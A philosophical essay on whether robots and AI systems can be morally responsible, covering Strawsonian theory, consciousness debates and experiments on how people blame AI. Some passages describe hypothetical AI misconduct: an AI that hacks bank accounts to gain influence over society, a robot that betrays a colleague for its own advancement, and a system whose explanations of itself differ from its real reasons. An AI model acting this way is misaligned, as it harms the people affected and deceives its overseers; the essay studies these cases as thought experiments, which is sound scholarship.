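Champagne objects, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, that no amount of blame can make a robot responsible if it lacks the right mental states, even if it answers every question as a responsible person would. He asks the reader to imagine being arrested as a spy while on holiday in China. The police demand to know where a secret briefcase is. You truthfully say that you don't know, which is also what a spy would say. State television broadcasts your refusal to cooperate, and over a billion people blame you. Their blame cannot make you guilty,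 just as it cannot make you know where the briefcase is.

The example refutes the view that blame creates guilt. It is less clear whether the example refutes Tigard's view, because he requires a machine to have at least some feature relevant to responsibility. The example also does not show that machines lack such features, which Champagne assumes when he compares the robot to the innocent tourist. The comparison would fail if a robot really had hidden the briefcase and knew where it was.

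Champagne's other main example, a news story from Quebec, supports his argument less well. A woman worked in hospitals as a nurse for 20 years before an official discovered that she was an impostor. No one could point to evidence that she was incompetent, but people still thought it mattered a great deal that she was not a real nurse. Champagne takes this as a sign that people care about what is real and will not be satisfied with artificial responsibility. But being a real nurse depends on a qualification that an institution confers. She objectively had none, but the status exists only because people created a practice of training and licensing nurses. Tigard could say that membership of the moral community is a little like this.

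Champagne has a better argument against relying on a robot's explanations of itself. Roboticists have found that the parts of a system that produce the most reassuring explanations need not be the parts that make it perform well, so a robot could act on one set of principles and report another. A car might therefore give a fluent account of why it braked that has little to do with the real reason. Humans have this problem too, as Gogoshin's point about rationalisation shows. But it does mean that a car's spoken answers would be less reliable than its computer records, and it makes technological answerability look rather weak.

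Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, replies that he used the two extremes only to draw distinctions, and that many people probably hold some combination of them. Champagne had remarked that once a jury has found someone guilty, he has been guilty all along. Tigard thinks this supports his own view that responsibility depends on our practices. This reading is a little unfair, because Champagne was assuming that the jury had used a proper method, and he says plainly that juries can be wrong. Champagne had also claimed that the objective view has been around too long for anyone to dislodge it. Tigard answers that Strawson's enormous influence shows otherwise.

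More importantly, Tigard concedes that AI is too different in kind from us to be a candidate for the sorts of responsibility we ascribe to each other. He maintains only that our attitudes and practices can adapt to it, and that responsibility is found mainly in the natural moral community, even if that community now contains artificial agents. This makes his position much easier to defend, but also less of an answer to whether a machine could belong to that community as people do. Few critics will object if people adapt by demanding clearer explanations from cars and correcting them when they fail. *Find the Gap*, which draws on Tigard's work, recommends something similar but would address the demands to the human designers and users, who can understand why the demands matter.

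Members of the moral community also hold others responsible, as well as being held responsible themselves. Gogoshin says she will concentrate on whether a robot could receive blame, and does not ask in detail whether it could blame others. A self-driving car could report reckless drivers to the police, but that would not be enough to show that the car holds them responsible. It might seem to be enough on her account of how blame works, because a report attaches an unpleasant consequence to bad driving. However, a speed camera does that too, and the people who installed the camera are the ones who hold drivers responsible.

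## Experiments on whether people blame machines

Psychologists had already found people who hold robots blameworthy when Collins wrote in 2022 that nobody does. Participants who read about a machine causing harm often give it some of the blame, sometimes nearly as much as they would give a human. On some readings of Strawson, these findings could help decide whether machines belong to the moral community, because the community's responses partly determine who its members are. Smith and Vickers also require a community to be disposed to react to a machine, though they do not think this is enough.

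### Robots, companies and people

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, had 513 people in the United States each read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting firm, or a robot "who can take his own decisions". The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether many people fell ill or heavy rain prevented any harm.

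Participants rated on seven-point scales how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered much more than what kind of agent Jarvis was. With the other factors set aside, knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame and the kind of agent for about 4%. Participants blamed the firm almost exactly as much as the employee, which fits Tollefsen's claim that people blame companies themselves. They blamed the robot somewhat less, but judged its action about equally wrong.

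Stuart and Kneer tested whether people say that a robot "knew" something only as a figure of speech. They asked participants how far they agreed with four descriptions: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis was aware, and that Jarvis had information. Participants showed no special preference for the more cautious descriptions when Jarvis was a robot. But they rated each description separately and could agree with all four, since anyone who knows something also has the information. The test would have been stronger if they had been forced to choose.

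The strangest result was that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, whereas people usually blame a careless person more if someone gets hurt. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. They favor the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible, whereas people can blame a robot freely when no one has been hurt. The evidence for the effect is thin, since the difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

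*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found the opposite pattern in three studies with 1,153 participants in total. In the first, an AI system rejects a job applicant, Taylor. In the other two, a hospital's AI system classifies Taylor as a non-critical patient, and after an eight-hour wait Taylor either gets medication or dies. The system gives either no explanation, a harmless one, such as Taylor's lack of experience, or a discriminatory one, such as that Taylor is a woman. Participants rated how much blame the system, its developer and the organisation using it deserved. In both hospital studies, participants blamed the system more when Taylor died.

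A discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer and, less strongly, for the organisation, but across the three studies it made almost no difference to blame for the system. This makes it harder to interpret the ratings as resentment in Strawson's sense. Resentment responds to disregard, and turning someone away because she is a woman clearly shows disregard. If participants had thought the decision expressed the system's own attitude to women, a discriminatory reason should have increased their blame for it. Many seem to have blamed the system simply because it made the decision.

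Participants' views on whether a machine can be blamed at all did predict how much they blamed it. When they explained their ratings, 417 stressed the machine's role or said that the system was to blame, while 174 rejected the idea of blaming a machine, for example by saying that "blame cannot be assigned to software". With other factors held constant, participants who gave the first kind of explanation blamed the machine about 1.8 points more on a seven-point scale, and those who gave the second kind blamed it about 1.4 points less. A statistical model that included the explanations accounted for 44% of the variation in blame for the machine, compared with only 3% for a model without them.

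These figures are less impressive than they look, because participants were explaining the same ratings that the model predicts. Someone who writes that the system is to blame has more or less repeated their rating. The study does show that people are divided, and that the division has little to do with how badly the machine behaved. In Strawson's terms, they disagree about whether machines are exempt. The researchers also told some participants that the system had learned its priorities without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how autonomous they thought it was, so views about a machine's autonomy may be hard to change.

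### Apologetic chatbots and robots with a gender

People are more sceptical when researchers ask directly whether chatbots are responsible. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 participants conversations in which a chatbot makes a mistake and apologises to a user called Alice. In one, Alice is interested in problem solving, the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching, and she asks whether it would have said the same to a boy. In another, it invents a citation, and in the third it gets a reservation time wrong.

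Participants gave chatbots an average rating of 2.53 out of 7 for having control over and responsibility for their decisions and the consequences. In explaining their answers, about 39% said that chatbots are only programmed code, 31% pointed to the humans who make or use them, and 30% said that they are machines without consciousness or emotions. Strawsonian machine compatibilists reject the first reason, but many of them accept the third, at least for machines that exist now.

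Yet many of the same participants expected to react to a chatbot's mistakes. The researchers averaged participants' ratings of two statements, that they would be angry and that they would not use the chatbot again. The average scores ranged from 3.27 to 3.69 out of 7, just below the midpoint, and did not differ significantly between the kinds of mistake. Because the score combines anger with a decision to stop using a product, it doesn't show how many people would feel resentment rather than the annoyance they feel at a slow computer.

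The participants also chose one apology from each of several pairs. They generally preferred the one that explained how the mistake happened, but in the gender case they favoured the one that acknowledged its effect on the user. They had no clear favourite for the invented citation. Because they had to choose an apology each time, their choices are little evidence of whether they thought a chatbot owed Alice one.

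Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, draw on earlier experiments to argue that reactions to a robot may also depend on things unrelated to what it did, such as its apparent gender. In one experiment, men liked male robots that refused a morally questionable command, but not female robots that did the same. In another, adolescents liked a robot that expressed negative emotions less if it was female and more if it was male. Mahmood and Huang found that men preferred apologetic voice assistants to sound female. Stedtler and Leventi fear that people will expect more apology and repair from robots that resemble members of disadvantaged groups, and will then treat human members of those groups in the same way.

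Most of these experiments measured liking rather than blame, and Stedtler and Leventi call for more research on blame. But if the bias extends to blame, it is a serious problem for any theory on which people's reactions determine who is responsible. On such a theory, a robot could be more responsible for a mistake because its manufacturer had given it a woman's voice.

### Experiments from 2026

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, report five experiments with participants in Britain and the United States. In each experiment, someone loses money because a human or an AI system hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less.

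When a user asked an AI only to make money and the AI decided to hack accounts, participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 74 and the user 50. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the averages were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. In a third version, the AI chose both the goal and the method, because money would give it more influence over society. Its average rating was 73, so choosing its own goal made no noticeable difference to how much participants blamed it.

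Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. A human who hacked the accounts on an AI's instructions received a blame rating of about 87, compared with 47 for an AI that obeyed a human. When told only to make money, a human who decided to hack got 94, compared with 74 for an AI that did the same. Participants therefore blamed machines a good deal, but less than people for the same conduct. The researchers suggest that people see an AI as less able to depart from its instructions. This fits an experiment by Furlough and colleagues, described by Stedtler and Leventi, in which participants blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as they blamed the surroundings, and an autonomous one almost as much as its human partner.

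Another of the experiments gives a reason not to take the blame ratings at face value. Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a software tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the language model 70 for blame and the tool 79. They are unlikely to have thought that the tool showed more contempt for the bank's customers than the model that had chosen the plan. They also rated the tool 78 for its causal contribution, so "blame" here may have meant little more than causing the loss. However, the two ratings do not always match. For the AI that obeyed an order to hack, participants gave a rating of 62 for causing the loss but only 47 for blame.

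In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice or the deletion of a company's data, and divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 people whose answers to both stories passed a check, 69 (about 36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants assigned the AI some fault in nearly 40% of judgements about a leaked manuscript, but in under 10% of judgements about a harmful weight-loss plan, a story in which the researchers had given the company no causal role.

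Participants also rated how far the AI systems they use every day can plan, control themselves, and feel pain and pleasure. These ratings were at most weakly related to how much fault they gave the AI in the stories. Two-thirds rated both pain and pleasure at zero, so many of those who blamed the AI probably did not think it could feel anything. By contrast, Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more. The results may differ because Nguyen and colleagues asked about everyday AI systems, not the ones in the stories.

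The jurors were judging legal fault, and had just learned to test for it by asking whether someone had taken reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether it was foreseeable. A person can conclude that an AI fails such a test without resenting the AI. None of the experiments tested other parts of the participant stance, such as arguing with an offender, accepting an excuse or deciding to forgive, and none included people whom a machine had really harmed. Lima and colleagues mention that people vandalised self-driving cars after one of them killed a pedestrian, but people also kick vending machines, so attacking a machine need not mean holding it morally responsible.

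### Whether reactions can make anyone responsible

If better experiments did find widespread resentment of machines, the implications for machine responsibility would depend on whether people are responsible because others hold them responsible, or the other way round. Shoemaker (2017), in *Response-Dependent Responsibility*, sets out three views on this by comparing blame with humour. He writes about anger rather than resentment because many philosophers now define resentment as including a judgement that someone has done wrong, which would decide the question in advance.

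Shoemaker rejects dispositional response-dependence, the view that the blameworthy is whatever typically makes people angry under standard conditions, much as the funny might be whatever typically makes them laugh. When people accuse someone, they point to what he did, such as breaking a promise, and not to how many others would be angry. Typical reactions can also be mistaken. A comedian may be popular without being funny, and a community that was angry with people who have profound intellectual disabilities would be wrong. Finally, nobody has explained which conditions are standard.

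The most popular alternative is that some property of the agent makes anger appropriate, whatever anyone feels. The usual proposal is that someone is blameworthy if he did something bad knowingly, voluntarily and under his own control. Shoemaker offers two counterexamples in which anger still seems appropriate. A roofer who throws slates to the ground without checking for passers-by may not realise that he is doing anything wrong. A man who laughs whenever a woman in a film is beaten has not chosen to find it funny.

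Shoemaker concludes that meriting anger is what blameworthy people have in common and what makes them blameworthy. He calls the corresponding view of humour "fitting response-dependence". Human sensibilities determine which features make anger fitting, but whether a particular person has those features is an ordinary fact, so a whole community can be wrong about it.

An opponent might reply that the roofer and the man in the cinema share something else, namely too little regard for others. Shoemaker's discussion of humour suggests an answer. If he shaved his head while his partner was away, shaving all of it would be as surprising as shaving only the front half, but only the half-shaved head would be funny. He thinks that nobody can say which surprises are funny without mentioning amusement. Similarly, it may be impossible to say how much regard is too little without mentioning anger. This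 is plausible, though it does not rule out a better definition. In *On Shoemaker's Response-Dependent Theory of Responsibility*, Heyndels and De Mesel also note that Shoemaker discusses only blameworthiness and anger, so gratitude to a helpful machine would need a separate argument.

The philosopher Patrick Todd had challenged the whole approach in 2016. He doubted that Strawsonians could say that holding people responsible comes before their being responsible and still have a plausible argument against libertarians. He argued, roughly, that the view is absurd if people are responsible whenever others resent them. If they are responsible only when it is appropriate to resent them, a libertarian can answer that this is appropriate only if their choices were undetermined. Todd thought a middle way would be a "neat trick, if it could be done", and Shoemaker's theory is an attempt at one.

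Todd's challenge can also be made about machines. Someone can accept that to be responsible is to merit anger, and still insist that nothing without feelings merits it. Shoemaker's theory does not rule this out. It implies only that if nothing without feelings merits anger, this is because of what human anger is like.

In *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility*, De Mesel and Heyndels respond to the objection that if practices fix the facts, people could make anyone responsible by treating them as responsible. As Heyndels later summarised it, they answer that practices help to fix the criteria for responsibility but not who meets them, much as the law decides that people become adults at 18 but not how old anyone is. The comparison is imperfect because the criteria for responsibility also depend on human nature, which people cannot change by voting.

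### A robot that most people resent

In a hypothetical town, delivery robots push through crowds on narrow pavements. One knocks over an old man and drives on, and 90% of the residents resent it.

On the dispositional view, the robot is responsible if the residents reacted under standard conditions. The remaining 10% are mistaken, however good their reasons. If the town got used to the robots and the resentment faded, an identical robot that did the same thing the following year would not be responsible. The view also gives no obvious way to decide whether standard conditions include knowing how the robot works. If half the residents would stop resenting it after reading its manual, it is unclear whether their reaction before or after reading it counts.

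For those who think that whether blame is appropriate depends on facts independent of our attitudes, the survey is at most evidence about whether the robot was responsible. They would ask whether the robot knew it was about to hit the man and could have stopped, and perhaps whether it was conscious. The judgment of such a large majority might still be useful evidence if people were good at detecting these things. But the experiments give little reason to think they are, since participants blamed a software tool more than the language model that directed it, and hardly cared whether a hiring system had rejected someone because she was a woman.

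On Shoemaker's theory, the answer depends on whether the robot merits anger. The residents may be angry at a robot that doesn't merit it, just as an audience may laugh at a comedian who isn't funny. If the robot drove on because its software treats a fallen person as one more obstacle, anger at its makers may be more fitting. Shoemaker later argued that companies are not accountable because they cannot feel remorse, which suggests that he would say the same of a robot that feels nothing. A robot that could see what it had done from the old man's point of view would be a much better candidate for accountability, even if only 10% of the town resented it.

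De Mesel and Heyndels can also say that 90% of the residents are wrong, because the criteria come from a whole practice and the robot may not meet them. However, their view seems to allow the criteria to change slowly. If, over several generations, people came to ask robots for their reasons, accept their excuses and forgive them, the criteria might come to include robots, though one town's anger is not a change of that kind. Natural facts would still limit how much the practice could change. One such fact may be that people stop being angry when they see remorse.

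This last view seems the most reasonable of the four. It explains why a majority can be wrong about the robot, without treating responsibility as something that would exist even if nobody had ever resented anyone. It also makes the experiments relevant, because they might show that a practice is beginning to change, although they cannot show that any particular machine meets the criteria.

### Machines that people find easy to blame

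If people's practices partly determine who is responsible, those who design machines may be able to influence who counts as responsible. Sars (2022), in *Engineering responsibility*, asks what would happen if people succeeded in closing responsibility gaps by adapting their practices to AI, as some hope. He argues that if engineers built machines that were fitting participants in exchanges of blame and response, they might be engineering responsibility itself. He thinks society should prepare for such machines if they are likely. To help readers imagine a resentful robot, he mentions R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, which communicates in beeps but whose indignation viewers easily recognise.

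How alarming this is depends on what makes something a fitting participant in the moral community. On the dispositional view, which is cruder than the one Sars describes, a company could make its product responsible by giving it a name, a face and a guilty expression. On Shoemaker's view, the company would have to give the machine whatever features really merit anger, and the machine would then be responsible without any trick. But his view also carries a risk, because human sensibilities set the standard for what merits anger. People who grew up among machines with guilty expressions might gradually lose their sense of the difference between guilt and a display of it.

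Companies might have a motive to build such machines, since customers who blame the product may not blame the manufacturer. The evidence that blame shifts in this way is mixed. Lima and colleagues found that participants who stressed the machine's role blamed its developer slightly more. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped or ignored safety tests, participants blamed the human user less but blamed the AI about as much as before.

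After participants had divided up the fault, Nguyen and colleagues told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide it again without the AI. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company. Often this was only because participants scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in about a quarter of cases the user or the victim got more than a proportional increase. One participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and lowered the company's from 40% to 30%. A company could therefore benefit from a machine that people find easy to blame, even if the law doesn't recognise the machine as a person. The experiment doesn't measure how large that benefit would be, because every participant began with the AI as a possible culprit. Researchers would also need jurors who had never had the chance to blame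 the machine.

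## The robot that behaves like us and feels nothing

If the people who blamed AI systems in these experiments meant moral blame, they may have been mistaken, because many philosophers hold that nothing without feelings can be morally responsible.

Imagine a robot that works in an office and behaves as a decent adult does. It keeps its promises, argues sensibly about politics, and asks colleagues what is wrong when they seem upset. Like most decent adults, it occasionally does something bad. A colleague, Maya, tells it in confidence that she is ill, and it tells the manager because it wants her place on a project. When Maya confronts it, it admits that it betrayed her, gives up the place, and never does anything like it again. But it felt no temptation beforehand or guilt afterwards, because it has no experiences at all. Maya resented the robot before she learned this, and the disagreement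 is about whether she should now stop.

The robot lacks phenomenal consciousness. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to be in pain. *Can machines have emotions?* (Vaidya 2024) explains the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between this and access consciousness, which a state has when its content is available for reasoning, speech and action. Some people with blindsight say they cannot see a pen in front of them, but reliably pick it up when an experimenter urges them to try. The robot is a little like this in everything it does. It can report that it told the manager, remember why, and take both into account when deciding what to do next. Unlike Blockhead, a machine Block imagined that converses by looking up replies its programmers have stored, the robot works out what to say and do. An objection to it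 therefore has to concern its lack of feeling, not a lack of reasoning.

### The case for exempting the robot

A Strawsonian can argue that the robot is exempt as follows.

1. Members of the moral community must be capable of reactive attitudes such as resentment and guilt.
2. Reactive attitudes are emotions, and having an emotion involves feeling something.
3. The robot cannot feel anything.
4. So the robot is not a member of the moral community.

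In *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Madva (2019) argues that moral responsibility requires phenomenal consciousness. He is responding to Neil Levy, who argued in 2014 that responsibility requires access consciousness but not phenomenal consciousness. Levy relied on philosophical zombies, which feel nothing but which he took to be functionally identical to human beings. He argued that zombies can do everything people can do, including deliberating and controlling themselves. Since people can do whatever is sufficient for moral responsibility, he concluded that zombies can too, and that phenomenal consciousness is therefore not necessary.

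Madva replies that Levy, in his first claim, assumes what he needs to prove. If blaming someone involves feeling something, people can do at least one thing that zombies cannot. Levy has also written that responsibility is linked to whether reactive attitudes are appropriate. Madva points out that to keep both views, Levy would probably have to deny that reactive attitudes need to be felt.

Madva thinks the lack of feeling matters both to being blamed and to blaming others. He finds it absurd to praise or blame something wholeheartedly if you are certain it can feel nothing in response, and he doubts that anyone could owe it praise. Even if a zombie could spot wrongdoing as well as any human, Madva thinks it would have no standing to resent a wrong, because it cannot care how people treat it or anyone else. The two points are related, since it seems especially wrong for something to blame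 others if blame can never hurt it.

He supports this with the case of Zed, an ordinary man who has short spells in which he feels nothing but acts exactly as usual. Zed tells a close friend, with tears in his eyes, how deeply sorry he is. The friend later learns that Zed was in one of these spells at the time. Madva doubts that Zed really apologised, and suggests that the friend might feel cheated and want to have the conversation again.

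The example is persuasive about apologies but less so about wrongs. Suppose that during one of his spells Zed empties his friend's bank account, knowing that this will ruin the friend. Few people would think that feeling nothing at the time excused him. Madva can accept this. He thinks that being a responsible agent at all requires a capacity to feel, which Zed has even during his spells, but that being responsible for a particular act need not involve any particular feeling. But if Zed has the capacity throughout, his story shows that people who can feel sorry disappoint their friends when they only seem sorry, and it cannot establish that the capacity is necessary.

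Madva's other example is Vera, who functions like everyone else except that blame feels good to her and praise hurts. He thinks people should resent her less for her failures and admire her more for her successes. He admits that she is hard to imagine, since people generally pursue what feels good. Even if she is possible, a natural reason to judge her less harshly is that her life must be confusing and painful, and that reason doesn't apply to the robot, which feels nothing.

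Another argument for exempting the robot is that it cannot understand what it did. Madva asks how a zombie could be to blame for hurting someone's feelings if it does not understand what feelings are. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) reports Kenneth Himma's 2009 argument that deliberation and understanding both require consciousness. If Himma is right, the office robot only seems to reason about whether to betray Maya. That would be a reason not to hold it responsible on almost any theory, including those that give emotions no special role.

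Most people seem to agree that the robot would not be responsible. Madva cites a 2015 study by Shepherd, in which participants imagined humanoid machines that acted just like humans. They tended to say that such machines would be morally responsible for acting badly if they had conscious sensations, but not otherwise. These answers do not fit easily with the mock jurors' verdicts, but nobody had asked the jurors to imagine a machine that certainly felt nothing.

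### What a robot can do without consciousness

Semler asks readers to imagine helping to build a robot that is a moral agent, but they cannot make it conscious. A moral agent, as she uses the term, can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She argues that the builders could succeed because none of the four main capacities a moral agent needs depends on phenomenal consciousness.

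The robot must be able to act intentionally, which on the standard theory requires beliefs, desires and intentions. People usually feel nothing when they believe that Switzerland is a country, and a lecturer who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard can want it without feeling a craving. The office robot could likewise want a place on the project without feeling anything.

The robot must also have moral concepts, and perhaps a concept of pain. Semler accepts that nobody has the whole concept of pain without knowing how pain feels. But people also think about pain as observers when someone else is suffering. They know that it is bad, that the sufferer wants it to stop, and how it affects behavior. She thinks this is enough to know what one owes to someone in pain. Rodogno had argued that nobody can fully grasp what "morally wrong" means without moral emotions, just as a blind woman with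 a device that detects the frequency of light cannot fully grasp what "red" means. Semler answers that the woman still has the concept of red and could even learn why blue makes people feel calm.

Responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts. If the quickest way home would injure a bystander, a responsive agent notices the danger, counts it as a reason against going that way, and would decide differently if the bystander were not there. Carissa Véliz objects that an agent must also "feel the pull" of moral reasons. Semler replies that people sometimes have to do what is right against the pull of their feelings. If a woman made a series of careful moral decisions and it turned out that no feeling had influenced them, nobody would conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

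The fourth capacity is moral understanding. Someone without it might still always act well by following a moral rulebook, without knowing why the rules were good. Semler adopts Alison Hills's account, on which understanding why something is wrong consists largely of abilities, such as following another person's explanation, giving one in your own words, and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities seems to require feeling.

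Semler points out that people's moral understanding goes far beyond their own experience, in reply to those who still think that understanding requires some experience of suffering. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters that someone is a refugee. Nobody can imagine what it is like for an octopus to suffer, yet people can understand why it is wrong to hurt one.

Semler acknowledges that all these people have felt something. Véliz thinks a moral agent needs only some sense of what pleasure and pain are, which everyone in the examples has and the robot lacks. Semler asks why such a small amount of experience should make so much difference when people learn so little from it about other kinds of suffering. Véliz could reply that they learn from it why suffering matters at all. A woman who has been in pain knows from experience that pain is bad, whereas the robot must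 take people's word for it or infer it from how hard they try to avoid pain.

That is a real difference in how they know, but it probably does not excuse the robot. The robot knew that Maya would be distressed, that she would have good reason to be, and that wanting her place on the project did not justify it. If a man learns that a joke hurts his neighbour and keeps telling it, he cannot defend himself by saying that he has never understood from experience why it hurts.

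Semler admits that her argument is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She also recognises that it will not convince people, such as Strawson and Shoemaker, whose theories of responsibility give emotions a central place. She rejects the first premise of the argument for exemption, at least as a condition of being responsible. In her view, the robot can be responsible even if it can never resent anyone or feel guilty.

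Some of what Semler says could still help a Strawsonian, because it suggests what quality of will might be in something that feels nothing. Her agent can want other people to do well for their own sake. She thinks it might even have more desires about others than about itself, since satisfying its own desires brings it no pleasure. If regard for others means giving their interests proper weight, the office robot can show it, and it showed Maya too little. Madva would say that a zombie has no good or ill will of the kind people care about. But if a human colleague had betrayed Maya, she could resent him for putting his career before her trust without supposing he felt any malice towards her, and the robot did much the same.

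### Antill on love and resentment

Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, also argues that functionally sophisticated AI could be an appropriate object of reactive attitudes such as love, even if it is not conscious. He infers that it could be an appropriate object of moral concern as well. De Ruiter reports that Antill takes a similar view of resentment.

An argument that people can appropriately love a robot would not show that it is responsible for anything, since parents love newborn babies, who are exempt from blame. Responsibility might follow if people can appropriately resent the robot. The coherence that Antill requires of an agent's values and goals would be relevant to resentment, because it would suggest that the betrayal came from the robot's own priorities and was not a random error.

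The step from reactive attitudes to moral concern is also disputable. Gogoshin and List, who separate responsibility from moral status, could agree that Maya's resentment was appropriate and still deny that she would wrong the robot by switching it off. Madva denies the robot both responsibility and moral status. He thinks that because nothing is at stake for zombies, they would lack the moral status that people recognise in much less intelligent creatures.

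Antill's conclusion concerns how people may respond to robots, so it does not by itself make the robot a full member of the moral community. Full members also hold others responsible, so the robot would need to be able to resent Maya if she betrayed its confidence.

### Emotions without feelings

A defender of the robot can accept that it needs reactive attitudes but deny that they have to be felt. Vaidya argues for a similar view of anger. He thinks anger is essentially a judgement, and he draws on Martha Nussbaum's account, in which an angry person believes that someone has willingly done significant harm to her or to something she cares about, and that it would be right to punish them.

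Vaidya's main argument concerns people who control their emotions. Through meditation and breathing exercises, people can reduce the feeling of anger and the tension in their bodies, sometimes almost to nothing, while continuing to judge that someone wronged them. A person might do this to get through a difficult meeting and act on the judgement afterwards. Vaidya concludes that neither the feeling nor the bodily tension is essential to anger, so a machine that can make the right kind of judgement can be angry.

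Vaidya considers the objection that the person goes through a series of different angers, each with its own feeling and bodily state. He replies that this would produce far too many kinds of anger, since every slight fall in her heart rate would create a new one. He is less convincing about emotions that conflict with people's judgements. Someone crossing a high bridge may be terrified while knowing that it is safe. Vaidya says that she may have the feelings that normally go with fear without being afraid, but most people who have frozen halfway across a bridge would say that they were afraid.

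The person in the meeting may also have stopped being angry and only remember her grievance. Even if she is still angry, she could feel her anger and has learned not to, so Madva's distinction between having a capacity and using it applies to her as it does to Zed. The argument does not show that something that had never been able to feel anything could be angry.

Forgiveness creates a further difficulty, because people who forgive give up their resentment but still believe that the other person wronged them. If they stopped believing it, they would be excusing the person rather than forgiving them. So resentment must involve more than the judgement that someone has done wrong.

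It might also include what resentment normally makes people do. Maya keeps thinking about the betrayal, wants the robot to acknowledge it, and confides in the robot less. A machine could have an internal state with the same causes and effects, and could forgive someone by letting go of that state while still believing that the person had wronged it. This is a functional account of resentment, which defines the emotion by what it does. Dong An's *Artificial reactive attitudes* (2025) relies on such an account when it argues for including AI in the exchange of reactive attitudes.

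Madva can imagine zombies having something that works like the push and pull of feelings, but he can't imagine it having the same moral significance if nobody could ever feel it. Defenders of functional accounts, however, don't have to show that the word "resentment" applies to a robot. Björnsson and Hess similarly attributed a moral equivalent of guilt to companies. If a robot has a substitute for resentment that lets it demand better treatment, listen to excuses and forgive, the robot can do much of what the moral community needs its members to do.

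### Guilt as error correction

The philosopher Zac Cogley describes such a substitute for guilt in his Gradient article *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. His opening example, from Robert Sparrow, is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow thought that perhaps nobody would deserve punishment, since the programmers may have taken every reasonable precaution, the commander did not order the attack, and the aircraft cannot suffer. Cogley thinks a future aircraft could itself deserve blame.

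Cogley argues that a robot working among people will sometimes make moral mistakes and will need to learn from their criticism, much as humans do. He calls the internal state that makes it learn this way machine guilt. The robot must be able to represent that it has done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and this representation must change how it evaluates its future options. It does not need to feel pain, and Cogley does not mind if people refuse to call the state guilt.

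For Cogley, something deserves blame if blaming it can properly serve the functions of blame. We blame partly to mark an action as wrong, and the aircraft's attack was wrong. We also blame to invite the wrongdoer to acknowledge the wrong. A robot with machine guilt could acknowledge it and tell people that it was changing its behavior. Cogley therefore thinks that the robot would deserve blame for what it did within the area its designers had trained it for.

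Error correction leaves out too much to be an account of guilt. A spam filter can detect that it has deleted an important message, weight that error more heavily than letting an advertisement through, and adjust itself. Cogley would say that the filter does not represent what it did as morally wrong. That is fair, but the account then depends mostly on that representation, which needs explaining.

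Guilt also differs from error correction in being about the past. A dying man may want very much to apologise to a brother he cheated, even though he will never have another chance to cheat him. If the office robot were going to be scrapped tomorrow, it would have no future mistakes to prevent, so machine guilt alone would give it no reason to approach Maya. The concept of a functional state allows for a better account, in which the robot would want to put things right with her for her sake, even if it learned nothing from doing so.

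Remorse may be beyond any functional account. Vaidya himself excludes rage, sympathy, empathy and compassion from his argument because he thinks they require feeling. If Shoemaker is right that remorse involves feeling some of the victim's pain, a machine of Vaidya's kind could be angry with Maya for wronging it but could not be remorseful when it wronged her. It could blame others without being able to respond to blame as victims want, which is the imbalance that Madva finds repugnant.

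### Ho on what robots may do to people

Someone could accept everything Semler says about what the robot can do and still think that it stands in a different relation to people. In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho considers robots that follow moral rules as well as people do, or better, but have no emotions or consciousness. He accepts that they are moral agents in the thin sense that their actions can meet or fail moral standards, but he denies that they have all the same moral reasons as a human in the same situation.

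Relationships often give one person a reason that another lacks. If a girl is drowning and her father and a stranger are both nearby and strong swimmers, her father has a stronger reason to save her. Ho thinks all human beings have a weaker relationship of this kind with each other. Following Gary Watson's reading of Strawson, he says that people are by default participants in relationships where they expect some goodwill, and that this gives them reasons to show concern even for strangers. He calls these human-relative reasons. Robots don't have them because they have no reactive attitudes.

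Ho applies this to interfering with people for their own good. In the film *I, Robot*, the detective Del Spooner and a girl called Sarah are drowning after a car accident. Spooner tells a robot to save Sarah, but it saves him because it calculates that he has a 45% chance of surviving and she has only 11%. He has distrusted robots ever since. Ho thinks his distrust is reasonable even if the robot did nothing wrong. If a person had overruled him, Spooner could have blamed that person, heard them explain that they meant no disrespect, and perhaps forgiven them. He can do none of this with the robot, so he has no way to resolve his anger. Ho concludes that, other things being equal, a person is better justified than a robot in overriding someone's wishes. Other things may not be equal, for example if the robot is a much better swimmer.

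Ho makes a similar point about blame. If a couple argue loudly in a shopping centre, other shoppers are entitled to complain, because the couple are showing them disrespect. He thinks a robot sent to do its owner's shopping would be meddling if it complained, since nobody can disrespect it. But the robot might complain on behalf of the people around it, as Strawson's indignant bystander does for a victim despite not being injured himself.

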